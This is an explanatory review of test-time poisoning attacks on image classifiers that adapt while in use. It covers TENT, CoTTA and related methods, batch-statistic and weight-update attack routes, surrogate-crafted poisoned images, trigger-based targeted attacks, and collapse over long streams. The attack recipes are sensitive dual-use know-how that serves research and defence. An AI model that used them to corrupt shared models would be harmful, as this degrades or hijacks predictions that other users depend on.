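# Test-time poisoning of continually adapting vision models

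## How a vision model learns from its test images

Test-time poisoning is an attack on image classifiers that keep training while people use them. Most classifiers learn once from labelled photographs, and their makers then freeze them, so nothing a user submits can change the model. Some newer systems adjust their own weights (the numbers that determine their answers) on the images they are classifying, without knowing the correct labels. This is called test-time adaptation, and the source model is the trained model before it adapts. One adapting model may serve many people, so each person's images can influence the answers others get. A poisoned image is one submitted to make the model worse for other users. Benign images are those submitted by ordinary users, and the benign error is the share of them that the model misclassifies. Researchers disagree about how many poisoned images it takes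 to raise the benign error and whether the model recovers afterwards. Much of this disagreement stems from how adaptation works.

### Damaged pictures and the benchmarks

Adaptation is attractive because frozen classifiers do badly on blurred, foggy or noisy pictures. To measure this, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, took the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and damaged them by algorithm in fifteen ways. Three are kinds of noise, four are kinds of blur, four imitate weather or light (snow, frost, fog, brightness), and four are digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation, JPEG compression). Most have a physical counterpart. Gaussian noise appears in dim light, motion blur when the camera moves, and frost when ice forms on the lens. Each type comes in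 five severities, so the benchmark, ImageNet-C, holds 75 damaged versions of the validation set. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply the same fifteen corruptions to the 10,000 test images of two collections of small pictures, which have ten and a hundred classes respectively.

Progress on clean photographs carried over only partly to corrupted ones. According to Hendrycks and Dietterich's figures, the widely used network ResNet-50 makes 45% fewer errors than the older AlexNet on clean ImageNet images, but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. In *Tent*, Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) tested an unadapted network on small images at the highest corruption severity and measured error rates of 40.8% on CIFAR-10-C and 67.2% on CIFAR-100-C.

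Hendrycks and Dietterich chose the corruptions without reference to any particular classifier. They used them to measure average-case robustness, which they contrasted with adversarial robustness, or performance under the worst small change an attacker could find. The accuracy figures used to support adaptation therefore come from image streams with no attacker. They also asked researchers not to train on the corrupted images, but adaptation methods do, though without labels and only as the images arrive.

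### Batch normalisation

Much of this adaptation happens in one kind of layer. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling each feature inside a network by its mean μ and variance σ² over the batch of images that the network is processing together:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

y = γ·x̂ + β

Here x is the feature's value for one image, and ε is a small constant that keeps the division stable. The network learns the scale γ and the shift β, called the affine parameters, along with its other weights. An image network has one such pair per channel, and the averages are taken over every position in every image of the batch.

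The output for one image therefore depends on the other images in its batch. Suppose four images give a feature the values 1, 2, 3 and 2. The mean is 2 and the variance is 0.5, so the third image's value is normalized to +1.41. If the fourth image is replaced with one that gives 10, the mean becomes 4 and the variance 12.5, and the third image's value is normalized to −0.28, even though that image hasn't changed.

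This dependence on the rest of the batch does no harm during training. Ioffe and Szegedy ruled it out for a model in use, writing that "we want the output to depend only on the input, deterministically". Their finished network therefore uses fixed averages over the training data instead of averages over the current batch.

Fixed averages fit poorly once the pictures change, because fog or noise shifts the features that the averages describe. The simplest form of test-time adaptation goes back to computing μ and σ² from the test batch and leaves every learned weight unchanged. In tests by Wang and colleagues, this cut the error on CIFAR-10-C from 40.8% to 17.3%. But it also restores the dependence between images that Ioffe and Szegedy had removed.

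### TENT

Wang and colleagues added a learning step to those recomputed statistics, and the result, TENT, is the method that most later work either attacks or tries to improve. Its objective is the entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ p_k log p_k

where p_k is the probability that the model gives to class k. Entropy measures how undecided a prediction is: it is zero when one class has all the probability and highest when every class has an equal share. The reasoning behind the choice is empirical. On corrupted pictures, predictions with lower entropy turned out to be right more often, so certainty can stand in for the missing labels.

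TENT runs as follows.

1. Before the first batch it discards the means and variances from training and freezes every weight except γ and β, which make up less than 1% of the parameters.
2. A batch arrives, of 64 images in the ImageNet experiments and 128 in the others. As the images pass through the network, each normalisation layer in turn computes μ and σ² from this batch.
3. The model returns its predictions.
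4. TENT computes the average entropy of those predictions and takes one gradient step to lower it, γ ← γ − η·∂H/∂γ and likewise for β, where η is a small step size.
5. The new γ and β stay. The batch's μ and σ² do not, and the next batch starts at step 2.

Because the gradient step comes after the answers, it cannot affect the batch that caused it. It affects the next one.

TENT reached 14.3% error on CIFAR-10-C and 37.3% on CIFAR-100-C, compared with 17.3% and 42.6% from recomputing the statistics alone. On both benchmarks, the model adapted to the test set before classifying it. On ImageNet-C, where the model adapted as the images came in, TENT reached 44.0%, compared with 49.9% from the statistics alone. On CIFAR-10-C, the statistics account for 23.5 of the 26.5 points of improvement, and the gradient step, which is the part that has a lasting effect on the model, accounts for the other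 3. The gradient step adds 5.3 points on CIFAR-100-C and 5.9 on ImageNet-C.

The original paper also reports cases where TENT failed. It brought no gain on CIFAR 10.1 and ImageNetV2, two test sets of natural photographs that other researchers had newly collected. When a network trained on handwritten digits was tested on house numbers, TENT raised the error from 71.3% to 79.8%. When Wang and colleagues used TENT to update all the weights, it never beat the unadapted model.

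### What lowering entropy does to an answer

Two classes are enough to show the mechanism. The network gives each class a raw score, its logit, and the gap z between the two logits fixes the probability p of the leading class. At p = 0.6 the gap is log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405. The slope of the entropy with respect to p is −log(p/(1 − p)), which is −z, and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Together they give

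dH/dz = −z·p(1 − p)

which at p = 0.6 is −0.405 × 0.24, or about −0.097. The slope is negative, so a step that lowers entropy widens the gap. If the step acted directly on the gap with a step size of 1, z would go from 0.405 to about 0.503 and p from 0.6 to 0.623.

This calculation doesn't use the correct label, so if the picture shows a cat and the network gives dog a probability of 0.6, the step raises that probability to 0.623. The size of the push also depends on the network's confidence. It is zero at an exact tie, peaks at about 0.22 when the leading class has a probability near 0.82, and falls to 0.045 at 0.99.

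With any number of classes, the slope for the logit of class k is

∂H/∂z_k = −p_k(log p_k + H)

and its sign depends on whether p_k lies above or below e^(−H). Classes above that threshold rise, classes below it fall. Take probabilities of 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15. The entropy is 1.01 and the threshold 0.364, so the first two classes both rise, with slopes of −0.095 and −0.038, while the third falls, with a slope of +0.133. A close runner-up can thus gain for a while at the expense of the outsiders. The leader still gains more than any rival, whatever the starting point, unless the leading classes are exactly tied.

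TENT changes the logits indirectly, by updating γ and β, which all images share, with the gradient averaged over the batch. Wang and colleagues relied on this sharing as a safeguard. Optimizing a single prediction has a trivial solution, which is to put all probability on whichever class is ahead, and they expected a batch of varied images to rule it out. The safeguard works as long as correct predictions dominate the average. When wrong predictions dominate, the updates reinforce them, and in the extreme case the model collapses, meaning it stops predicting some classes that still occur.

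### Continual and episodic adaptation

TENT performs continual adaptation, meaning that it has no stopping point and each update starts from the weights left by the previous one. Wang, Fink and colleagues (2022) made this a research setting in *Continual Test-Time Domain Adaptation*, where conditions keep changing and the model sees only the current images, never returning to the training data. In episodic adaptation, by contrast, the system restores the source weights after every image or batch. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* that an episodic model cannot build on what it learned from earlier images, so it gains little from a long stream.

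Carrying everything forward can also raise error. In the 2022 experiments, TENT averaged 20.7% error when it went through the fifteen corruptions of CIFAR-10-C in sequence at the highest severity. Resetting it to the source weights at each new corruption reduced the error to 18.6%, while recomputing the statistics without any learning gave 20.4%. Resetting this way requires a signal that conditions have changed, which a deployed system seldom has. On CIFAR-100-C, continual TENT's error rose from 37.2% on the first corruption to 90.4% on the fifteenth, without any attack.

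### CoTTA

In that paper, Wang and colleagues proposed CoTTA as their answer, and it is the second method that recurs throughout the literature on poisoning. It replaces entropy with pseudo-labels, which are a model's own predictions used as if they were correct labels, and takes them from a steadier model than the one in training. CoTTA keeps a frozen copy of the source model and two working copies, a student and a teacher. Gradient steps update the student. The teacher's weights are a slowly moving average of the student's past weights, and its predictions serve as both the pseudo-labels and the answers that users receive.

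1. The source model classifies the incoming image. If its confidence reaches a set threshold, the teacher's plain prediction becomes the pseudo-label. If not, the teacher classifies 32 randomly altered copies of the image, with changes of colour, position, blur and noise, and the average of those predictions becomes the pseudo-label.
2. The student takes a gradient step that brings its prediction closer to the pseudo-label. All its trainable weights move, not only γ and β.
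3. The teacher moves a little towards the student: θ′ ← αθ′ + (1 − α)θ, where θ′ stands for the teacher's weights, θ for the student's, and α is close to 1.
4. Each individual weight of the student returns to its source value with probability 0.01.

The last step, random restoration, acts quickly even though each weight has only a 1% chance of being restored at each step. The chance that a given weight has never been restored after n steps is 0.99ⁿ, which falls to about one half at 69 steps. But a restored weight immediately resumes training under a teacher that still carries the adaptation, so restoration reduces drift but does not eliminate it.

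On the same sequence of fifteen corruptions where continual TENT had 20.7% error, the moving-average teacher alone had 18.3%. Adding the altered copies lowered this to 17.4%, and adding restoration lowered it to 16.2%. The gain is less reliable over much longer streams. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation*, a 2026 re-examination of such methods, ran CoTTA through CIFAR-10-C 100 times in a row. Even with an averaging factor of 0.9999, which makes the teacher change very slowly, accuracy eventually fell below that of a rival technique.

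### Other methods

Most of the other methods that attackers have tested keep TENT's outline and change which images count, or how far the weights may travel.

- RPL, from *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), trains on the model's top prediction with a loss, (1 − p^q)/q, that gives doubtful pseudo-labels less weight than the usual cross-entropy does.
- EATA, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, skips images with high entropy and images whose predictions resemble the recent average, and penalises changes to the weights that matter most for the original task.
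- SAR, which Niu and colleagues proposed a year later, also drops high-entropy images, looks for weights around which the entropy surface is flat so that a bad step does less damage, and resets the model when its average entropy falls suspiciously low.
- ROID, by Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*, favours confident and varied predictions, mixes a little of the source weights back in after every step, and corrects its answers for how common each class currently is.
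- RoTTA, by Yuan, Xie and Li (2023), in *Robust Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Scenarios*, trains a student and teacher on a memory bank of recent, confident images with equal room for each predicted class, and normalises with a moving average of past statistics.

*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR with a penalty on the features themselves to further guard against collapse. RoTTA's training batches consist entirely of images stored in its memory bank, so they lag behind when conditions change often. *BP-TTA* (2026) addresses this weakness.

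### Two routes from one user to another

*Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) identifies two separate ways one user's image can change the model's answer for another user's image.

One route is through the shared batch statistics. Every image contributes to μ and σ² at every normalisation layer, so changing one image shifts the features of all the others in its batch, as in the four-image example above. In TENT this effect ends with the batch, because the next batch has its own statistics. The other route is through the weights. A poisoned image alters the gradient step that updates γ and β, and continual adaptation keeps the change, so it also affects people whose images never shared a batch with the attacker's. This effect starts with the next batch, and nothing in TENT ends it.

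The weight updates are not fully independent of the statistics. Distorted statistics alter the predictions on benign images in a poisoned batch, and the gradients from those predictions can push the weights the wrong way. In systems that update before giving their final answer, which Wu and colleagues describe, the weight change also affects the predictions on the current batch.

RoTTA's statistics are a moving average, so they carry over from one batch to the next. So do those of DUA, which adapts only the statistics. Group and layer normalisation, common alternatives to batch normalisation, do not depend on how images are batched, so one image cannot affect another through the statistics, though users still share the weights. Episodic adaptation prevents the weights from carrying changes forward, but images within a batch can still affect one another.

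Errors on benign images in the poisoned batch may come from that batch's statistics, in which case they can disappear with the next batch. Errors on later, clean batches are the evidence that an attack has changed the model's weights for the worse.

### What an attacker can see

Attacks also differ in how much of the target the attacker is assumed to see. In a white-box attack, the attacker sees the model's current weights, after all the adaptation so far. Wu and colleagues assume this access and also let the attacker read the benign images in the same batch. They give a malicious insider as an example of such an attacker.

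In a grey-box attack, the attacker has only the original model or something like it. Su, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* that this is closer to practice, since the updates happen on the operator's servers while many original models can be downloaded publicly. Their attacker knows the architecture and initial weights, and crafts poisoned images on a surrogate model, a stand-in for the target. The attacker trains the surrogate to match the target's replies to the attacker's own queries. In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, by Cong, He and colleagues (2023), the attacker does not see the target's weights or even its answers, but knows what sort of data it was trained on and trains a surrogate on similar data.

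A black-box attacker sees only the answers to its own queries. Under the strict definition in *R.I.P* (Hoang, Vo and Do, 2024), the attacker cannot see the model's architecture, weights or gradients, the choice of adaptation method, or other people's queries, before or during the attack.

Papers do not apply these labels consistently. Hoang and colleagues list the attack by Cong and colleagues as white-box, while Su and colleagues call it grey-box, which fits better because the attacker never sees the adapted weights. The levels are also not strictly ordered by access, because this grey-box attacker does not need the model's answers, which are all a black-box attacker has. Access to other users' images is a separate assumption from access to weights. Su and colleagues reject it because an ordinary cloud service does not show one customer what another has submitted.

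## The case that a few crafted images can break an adapting model

The first researchers to raise the alarm began with how a frozen classifier can be protected. An attacker can fool one by altering the picture it is about to classify or by corrupting its training data, but not if the picture's owner and the developer keep both safe. Wu and colleagues argue that test-time adaptation removes both protections, because the model learns from whatever strangers submit and the attacker never has to touch the victim's picture. Cong and colleagues wrote of safety-critical uses that "exposing the model modification right to the adversaries is irresponsible". On this view, anyone who sends a query to an adapting service slightly changes the model.

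The evidence comes mainly from one experiment in 2020 and two sets of attacks in 2023. They cause damage in different ways, and not all of them show a lasting change to the model.

### Rotated photographs

*Lethean Attack* (Perry, 2020) targets test-time training (TTT), which Sun and colleagues proposed the same year. A TTT network uses shared layers for its main task, naming the object in a picture, and for a second task, identifying how far the picture has been rotated (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). The second task needs no human labels because the system makes the rotations itself. When a test image arrives, the system rotates it to all four positions, measures the error on the rotation task, takes a gradient step to reduce that error, and then names the object. In the online version, the updated weights carry over to the next image.

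Learning about rotation helps with naming objects only if the two tasks pull the shared weights the same way. Let l_m be the loss on the main task, l_s the loss on the rotation task, θ the shared weights and η the step size. After one step on the rotation task, the main loss is approximately

l_m(θ − η∇l_s) ≈ l_m(θ) − η⟨∇l_m, ∇l_s⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the inner product of the two gradients. If the inner product is positive, the step lowers the main loss too. If it is negative, the step raises it. Perry's idea was to submit images that make it negative.

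Images that can break an adapting model are easy to find. The attacker takes a photograph from the model's training set, rotates it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and submits it. The system labels every input as if it were upright, so all four of its rotation labels are wrong, and the gradient step undoes part of what the network had learned about orientation. Performance on the main task also drops because it relies on the same layers. The experiment is more convincing than Perry's theoretical argument for this, which is loose because it assumes that several correlations between gradients are strong enough to imply another one.

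Perry trained a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10 to 90.2% accuracy, then fed it rotated training images one at a time, keeping every update. After every 50 images, Perry switched adaptation off and measured accuracy on the ordinary test set. A few dozen images greatly reduced accuracy, and about 1,000 brought it down to roughly 10%, chance level for ten classes. When Perry repeated the procedure with random pixels, they had no effect. Photographs with severe Gaussian noise, or with pixel changes designed to fool the classifier directly, caused slower, milder forgetting.

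The attack damaged the model's weights. The network used group normalisation, which rules out batch statistics as the cause, and adaptation was off during the tests. But the stream contained no benign images that might have helped the model recover, and the attacker had the model's training images. Perry offered the attack as a way to study how robust such models are, not as a warning against online learning, while the papers of 2023 treated such attacks with more concern.

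### Poisoning the shared batch

Wu and colleagues targeted methods that adapt to a whole batch at once, including TENT. In their Distribution Invading Attack, a few poisoned images cause the model to misclassify other people's images in the same batch. They describe the attacker's task as an optimisation problem with two levels:

choose X_p to minimise L(θ*(X_p ∪ X_b))

Here X_p stands for the poisoned images, X_b for the benign images in the batch, and θ*(X) for the model after it has adapted to the batch X. The inner level is the adaptation itself, in which the system minimises its own loss, such as entropy. The outer level is the attacker's choice of pixels, which has to take that adaptation into account. The attacker's loss L depends on the goal:

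- In a targeted attack, L is low when the adapted model gives one particular benign image a wrong label that the attacker has picked.
- In an indiscriminate attack, L is low when the model does badly on all the benign images. To calculate it, the attacker needs their correct labels.
- In a stealthy targeted attack, L combines the targeted goal with a penalty for errors on the other benign images.

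Solving both levels means working out how each pixel affects the weight update, and then how the update affects the predictions. Wu and colleagues mostly avoided this by treating the learned weights as if the update left them unchanged, so the attacker only had to account for the batch's means and variances. This shortcut usually changed the success rate by less than a percentage point, sometimes in the attacker's favour, and cut computing time about tenfold. It also means the attacker doesn't need to know which adaptation method the operator chose.

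With the shortcut, the attack works entirely through the normalisation layers. Consider one such layer and a batch of n images. If the attacker raises a poisoned image's feature value by a small amount d, the normalised value of a benign image changes by about

−d·(1 + x̂_b·x̂_p) / (n·σ)

where x̂_b and x̂_p are the normalised values of the benign and the poisoned image, and σ is the standard deviation over the batch. The 1 comes from the shift in the mean and the product x̂_b·x̂_p from the shift in the variance. A larger batch dilutes the effect, but a poisoned image with an extreme value has more influence than an ordinary one. These small shifts add up over many channels and layers. The ResNet-26 network that Wu and colleagues used on the CIFAR benchmarks has 28 normalisation layers.

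The attacker crafts the images by repeating four steps 500 times: run the batch through the model, recompute the statistics, measure L, and move each pixel of the poisoned images by 1/255 in the direction that lowers L. The main experiments had no perturbation budget, so poisoned images could have any valid pixel values. Each batch held 200 images at the middle level of corruption. For each batch, Wu and colleagues picked a benign image and a wrong label at random, then checked whether the model gave the image that label.

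| Benchmark | Poisoned share of batch | Success, statistics only | Success, TENT | Lowest success among six methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 5% | 25.87% | 23.20% | 23.20% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 10% | 55.47% | 45.73% | 45.73% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20% | 92.80% | 83.87% | 82.93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 5% | 46.80% | 26.40% | 26.13% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10% | 93.73% | 72.80% | 71.60% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20% | 100% | 100% | 99.87% |
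| ImageNet-C | 2.5% | 80.80% | 75.73% | 57.87% |
| ImageNet-C | 5% | 99.47% | 98.67% | 92.80% |
| ImageNet-C | 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On ImageNet-C, ten poisoned images in a batch of 200 almost always made the model give another user's image the label the attacker chose. On CIFAR-10-C, the same number worked only about a quarter of the time.

The system in the "statistics only" column, which recomputes the means and variances but learns nothing, was the most vulnerable of the six. Adding a weight update made the attack slightly less successful, as expected when the attacker ignores that update. The learned weights carried over between batches, but Wu and colleagues measured success only within each poisoned batch, so their results do not establish that the attack damages the model for later users.

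Indiscriminate attacks also worked. When 20% of a batch was poisoned, TENT's error on benign images rose from 10.47% to 27.01% on CIFAR-10-C and from 33.31% to 54.44% on CIFAR-100-C. On ImageNet-C, poisoning 10% of the batch raised it from 45.45% to 75.01%.

The attack still worked when the poisoned images had to look normal, but it needed more of them. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, at which Wu and colleagues found the changes almost imperceptible, near-certain success on ImageNet-C required 32 poisoned images per batch instead of 16. They also disguised the attack by optimising artificial snow or fog on clean images and adding these to batches of snowy or foggy ones. With 20 such images, the attack succeeded in 64% to 84% of cases, depending on the weather and the adaptation method. On CIFAR-10-C, the stealthy version of the attack, with 40 poisoned images, kept its success rate above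 75% while lowering accuracy on the other benign images by only about 2 points.

Wu and colleagues hypothesise that extra normalisation layers make a network easier to attack when the attacker has enough poisoned images. They tested the attack on CIFAR-10-C against VGG-19, which has 16 such layers, and a wide residual network with 25, with both models adapting only by recomputing their normalisation statistics. With 40 poisoned images, the attack succeeded 79% of the time against VGG-19 and 94% against the wide residual network. With only ten, it succeeded about 42% of the time against VGG-19 and 16% against the wide residual network. Their initial hypothesis did not include the condition about the number of images.

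### Crafting images without seeing the target

Cong and colleagues gave the attacker much less information than Wu and colleagues did, and aimed at the answers that come after the attack. Their attacker crafts poisoned images on a surrogate model and then submits them. The attacker knows which adaptation method the target uses and crafts the images accordingly:

- Against TTT, the attacker turns an image to each of the four positions and changes its pixels to increase the surrogate's rotation loss there. Three passes through the four positions produce one image that misleads the rotation task at every angle. Perry got a similar effect by turning the photograph, whereas here the photograph stays upright.
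- Against TENT, the attacker changes the pixels over 200 small steps to make the surrogate's prediction as undecided as possible, which means raising its entropy. This requires no label. The same images serve against RPL, on the reasoning that higher entropy lowers the probability of the top class and so raises RPL's loss.
- Against DUA, the attacker simply adds Gaussian noise. No surrogate is necessary.

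For the first two rules, the attacker also randomly resizes the image while crafting it. This makes the changes less dependent on quirks of the surrogate and more likely to work on a different network.

Noise works against DUA because DUA keeps a moving average of the statistics, which carries a disturbance forward. The weight given to each new image shrinks over time. With Cong and colleagues' settings, it falls from about 10% for the first image to about 0.5% for the hundredth. A newly started model is therefore much easier to disturb than one that has been running for a while. This probably contributed to their most quoted result, a large loss of accuracy after only ten noisy images.

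The targets were ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The surrogates were trained on ImageNet images shrunk to the same size as CIFAR images. For the attacks on TENT and RPL, the surrogate was VGG-11, which has a different architecture from the targets. The default perturbation budget was 32/255, about an eighth of a pixel's full range and four times the budget that Wu and colleagues called almost imperceptible, so a person might well notice something odd in these images.

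Cong and colleagues tracked the damage using 1,000 separate test images, either clean or with one of three severe corruptions: glass blur, fog or reduced contrast. For TENT and RPL, the model adapted to these benign images before classifying them, so its batch statistics came from benign images alone. TTT again used group normalisation. Any loss of accuracy for these three methods therefore came from changed weights, and this kind of evidence was missing for the Distribution Invading Attack.

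TTT lost the most accuracy. On glass-blurred CIFAR-10 pictures, the ResNet-18 model's accuracy fell from about 63% to 30.87% after 50 poisoned images and to 26.97% after 100. With TENT, the ResNet-18 model trained on CIFAR-10 lost less, dropping 12.53 points on fog, 15.20 on contrast and 6.5 on glass blur after 40 fully poisoned batches. RPL lost 7.73 points on fog and 10.07 on contrast. The CIFAR-100 version of ResNet-18 lost more with TENT than the CIFAR-10 version, about 20 points on both clean and glass-blurred pictures.

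Each batch held 200 images, so 40 batches means 8,000 images, all poisoned, which is far more than "a few". But the difference between TTT and TENT looks smaller when measured in updates. TTT updates after every image, so 50 images give the attacker 50 updates, while 8,000 images give only 40 updates of TENT. Cong and colleagues suggest that TTT is also weaker because it changes the whole feature extractor, whereas TENT and RPL change only the affine parameters.

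"Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models" concludes that adaptation methods without a rigorous security assessment are unfit for real deployment, although it also reports that the poisoned models recovered after enough benign images.

### Whether high entropy causes large updates

The attack on TENT needs an explanation, since raising entropy does not by itself produce a wrong answer. Cong and colleagues point to the loss values, where the poisoned images had higher entropy than benign ones on both the target and the surrogate model. Su and colleagues add the missing step, that such images "would induce high updating gradient", but this is only partly true.

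The slope of the entropy H with respect to the logit of class k is −p_k(log p_k + H), which *Local Margin Restoration for Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026) also derives. When the prediction is exactly uniform, log p_k equals −H, so the slope is zero for every class. If the attacker fully succeeded in maximising entropy, the poisoned images would therefore give TENT no gradient. The slopes also approach zero near certainty and are largest in between, as in the two-class case, which *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation* (2021) plots.

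Suppose a ten-class model assigns probability p to the leading class and splits the rest equally among the other nine. The slope of TENT's loss with respect to the leading class's logit then has size p(1 − p)·log(9p/(1 − p)). For RPL, the size is p^q·(1 − p), with q = 0.8 in the experiments by Cong and colleagues.

| Leader's probability | Entropy | Size of slope, TENT | Size of slope, RPL |
|---|---|---|---|
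| 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 0.67 | 1.36 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| 0.50 | 1.79 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| 0.20 | 2.26 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| 0.10 | 2.30 | 0 | 0.14 |

For TENT, the slope increases with entropy until the top class's probability falls to about two thirds, then shrinks and becomes small near a uniform prediction. The explanation therefore holds for images that make a confident prediction moderately uncertain, but not for images that make it nearly uniform.

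The poisoned images in the experiment seem to have been the kind that helps an attacker. Cong and colleagues plot the average entropy of the batches fed to TENT on a scale that ends at about 0.8, far below the ten-class maximum of 2.30. In the example, an entropy of 0.8 corresponds to a leading-class probability of about 0.84 and a slope of about 0.52, at a point where the slope still increases with entropy. An average can hide a few extreme images, but the typical poisoned image was nowhere near uniform. The attack fell well short of its objective, which helped it against TENT.

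The table also suggests that RPL lost less accuracy than TENT because its updates were smaller. At a probability of 0.9, RPL's slope is less than a quarter of TENT's. Smaller updates would also explain why Cong and colleagues found that RPL gained less from benign images. Unlike TENT's slope, RPL's does not fall to zero when the prediction is uniform, because RPL always trains towards whichever class the model ranks highest.

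The size of an update doesn't show whether it harms the model. An image that the model classifies correctly but with low confidence can produce a large, beneficial update. To avoid this, Su and colleagues tested an attack objective that pushes the probability of the correct class towards zero and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong classes. On CIFAR-10-C, TENT's benign error was 19.72% without an attack and 33.78% under a version of the entropy attack. It rose to 63.00% under the new objective, even when the attacker crafted the images on the same original model and without the other improvements that Su and colleagues proposed.

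The difference is better explained by the leading class now being almost always wrong, so sharpening the prediction reinforces an error. More entropy cannot account for it, because a prediction spread evenly over nine classes has slightly less entropy than one spread over ten. The nine-class prediction would also give TENT a slope of zero if the attacker achieved it exactly. High entropy helps the attacker by giving a confident image more influence, but the direction of the update matters at least as much.

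### Later attacks

*FedPoisonTTP* (2025) extends this argument to federated systems, in which a model adapts separately for each client. It cites the two 2023 attacks as evidence that only a few poisoned images can substantially degrade an adapting model. That description is fair for the Distribution Invading Attack on ImageNet-C and for the attack on TTT, but not for TENT's losses after 8,000 poisoned images.

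The attacker's goal has also shifted from breaking the model to controlling its predictions. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, argue that a rational attacker gains little from a model that performs badly for everyone. Their attacker wants the model to give a chosen label to any image that carries a trigger, such as a small patch, and to behave normally otherwise. The attacker needs the original model, which may be public, but doesn't need to see other users' images or know which adaptation method is used.

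The attacker prepares by repeatedly dividing a private collection of images into three groups. One group carries the trigger and represents the victims, another carries the poisonous pixel changes, and the third represents ordinary users. The attacker then adjusts the pixel changes so that the triggered images receive the chosen label while predictions for the ordinary images stay the same. These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the optimisation steps, so Nguyen and Nguyen prioritised the first. The attack succeeded about 90% of the time.

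The poisoned images still have to be in the same batch as the victim's picture. In this respect, the attack is more like Wu and colleagues' than Perry's. Perry's rotated photographs changed the model's weights, so they affected people who used it later.

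## The case that ordinary images are enough to cause collapse

Perry's attack needed only rotated photographs. Other researchers think an attacker may not need to alter images, because the weakness lies in self-training. Over a long stream, the mistakes that an adapting model learns from its own predictions can come to dominate even without an attack, so an attacker would only have to push the model in the direction it already drifts.

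There is strong evidence that adapting models can decay without an attack, depending on the images and the settings. The evidence that an attacker can exploit the same process comes mainly from one paper.

### Long streams with no attacker

Researchers used to test continual adaptation on ImageNet by joining the fifteen corruptions at the highest severity into one stream of 750,000 images. Press, Schneider and colleagues (2023), in *RDumb*, argued that this stream was too short to reveal slow decay. It was also uneven, because some corruptions are much harder than others. They built a longer benchmark, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC):

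1. Each image receives two corruptions, one after the other, with severities from 0 to 5 in steps of 0.25.
2. For each combination, Press and colleagues measured the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50 on 5,000 ImageNet validation images. This took more than 463 million classifications.
3. A run fades one corruption out while another fades in, along a path of severities that keeps the unadapted model's accuracy near a fixed target. The second corruption then gives way to a third, and so on.
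4. At each step along the path, the stream supplies 1,000, 2,000 or 5,000 randomly cropped and flipped images.

The benchmark combines three target accuracies (about 34%, 17% and 2%), three speeds and three orderings of the corruptions, for a total of 27 runs of 7.5 million images each. At 64 images per batch, each run has about 117,000 updates. Because the difficulty stays level, a steady fall in accuracy suggests that the adaptation is the cause, not harder images.

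| Accuracy on CCC (%) | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted model | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Statistics only | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| RPL | 7.5 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA (EATA without its penalty on weight changes) | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |

Of the existing methods that update weights, only EATA stayed above the unadapted model at all three difficulties. When Press and colleagues replaced the ResNet-50 with a vision transformer, EATA also fell below the unadapted model, scoring 38.5% on the medium runs compared with 42.0% without adaptation. Recomputing the batch statistics without learning anything helped throughout, so the decay comes from the learning step.

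Press and colleagues also built a toy model to show how lowering entropy can improve accuracy at first and reduce it later. The model uses one batch-normalisation layer and one linear layer to separate two clouds of points in a plane. The corruption rotates the clouds slightly and adds noise, mostly across the direction that separates them. When the variance of that noise was 4, TENT's updates reached a good setting and stayed there. When it was 25, the updates moved past the good setting until the model relied on the noise, which let it make confident but inaccurate predictions.

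Newer methods have only partly solved the problem. Lim, Hwang and Lee (2026) tested a range of methods on CCC in *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation*. On the hard runs, their unadapted model scored 1.27%, RoTTA 0.69%, EATA 0.82% and ROID 12.48%. Press and colleagues had measured 8.7% for EATA with the same type of network. Press and colleagues had changed EATA so that it didn't need clean images to estimate which weights matter, which may explain part of the gap.

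*Continual Test-Time Adaptation via Entropy Sensitivity-Guidance in Strict Online Setting* (2026) studies models that update after every image, with no batch to average out errors. In its experiments, SAR and a model with periodic resets both occasionally collapsed.

### Two definitions of collapse

Press and colleagues call a model collapsed when its accuracy falls below that of the unadapted model. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, define collapse as the loss of classes that still occur. Formally, a model has collapsed from step τ if there is some set of classes S for which

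Pr(Y_t ∈ S) > 0, but Pr(Ŷ_t ∈ S) → 0 as t → τ

where Y_t is the true class of an image at step t and Ŷ_t is the predicted class. Hoang and colleagues add that only a reset can rescue such a model, which is a separate claim about recovery.

A model can meet one definition of collapse without meeting the other. Suppose ten classes are equally common, and an adapted model is right 90% of the time on nine of them but never predicts the tenth. Its overall accuracy is 81%, so if the unadapted model scores 56.5%, adaptation has improved accuracy even though the model no longer predicts one class. A model can also become less accurate than the unadapted one while still predicting every class, if its mistakes are spread across the classes.

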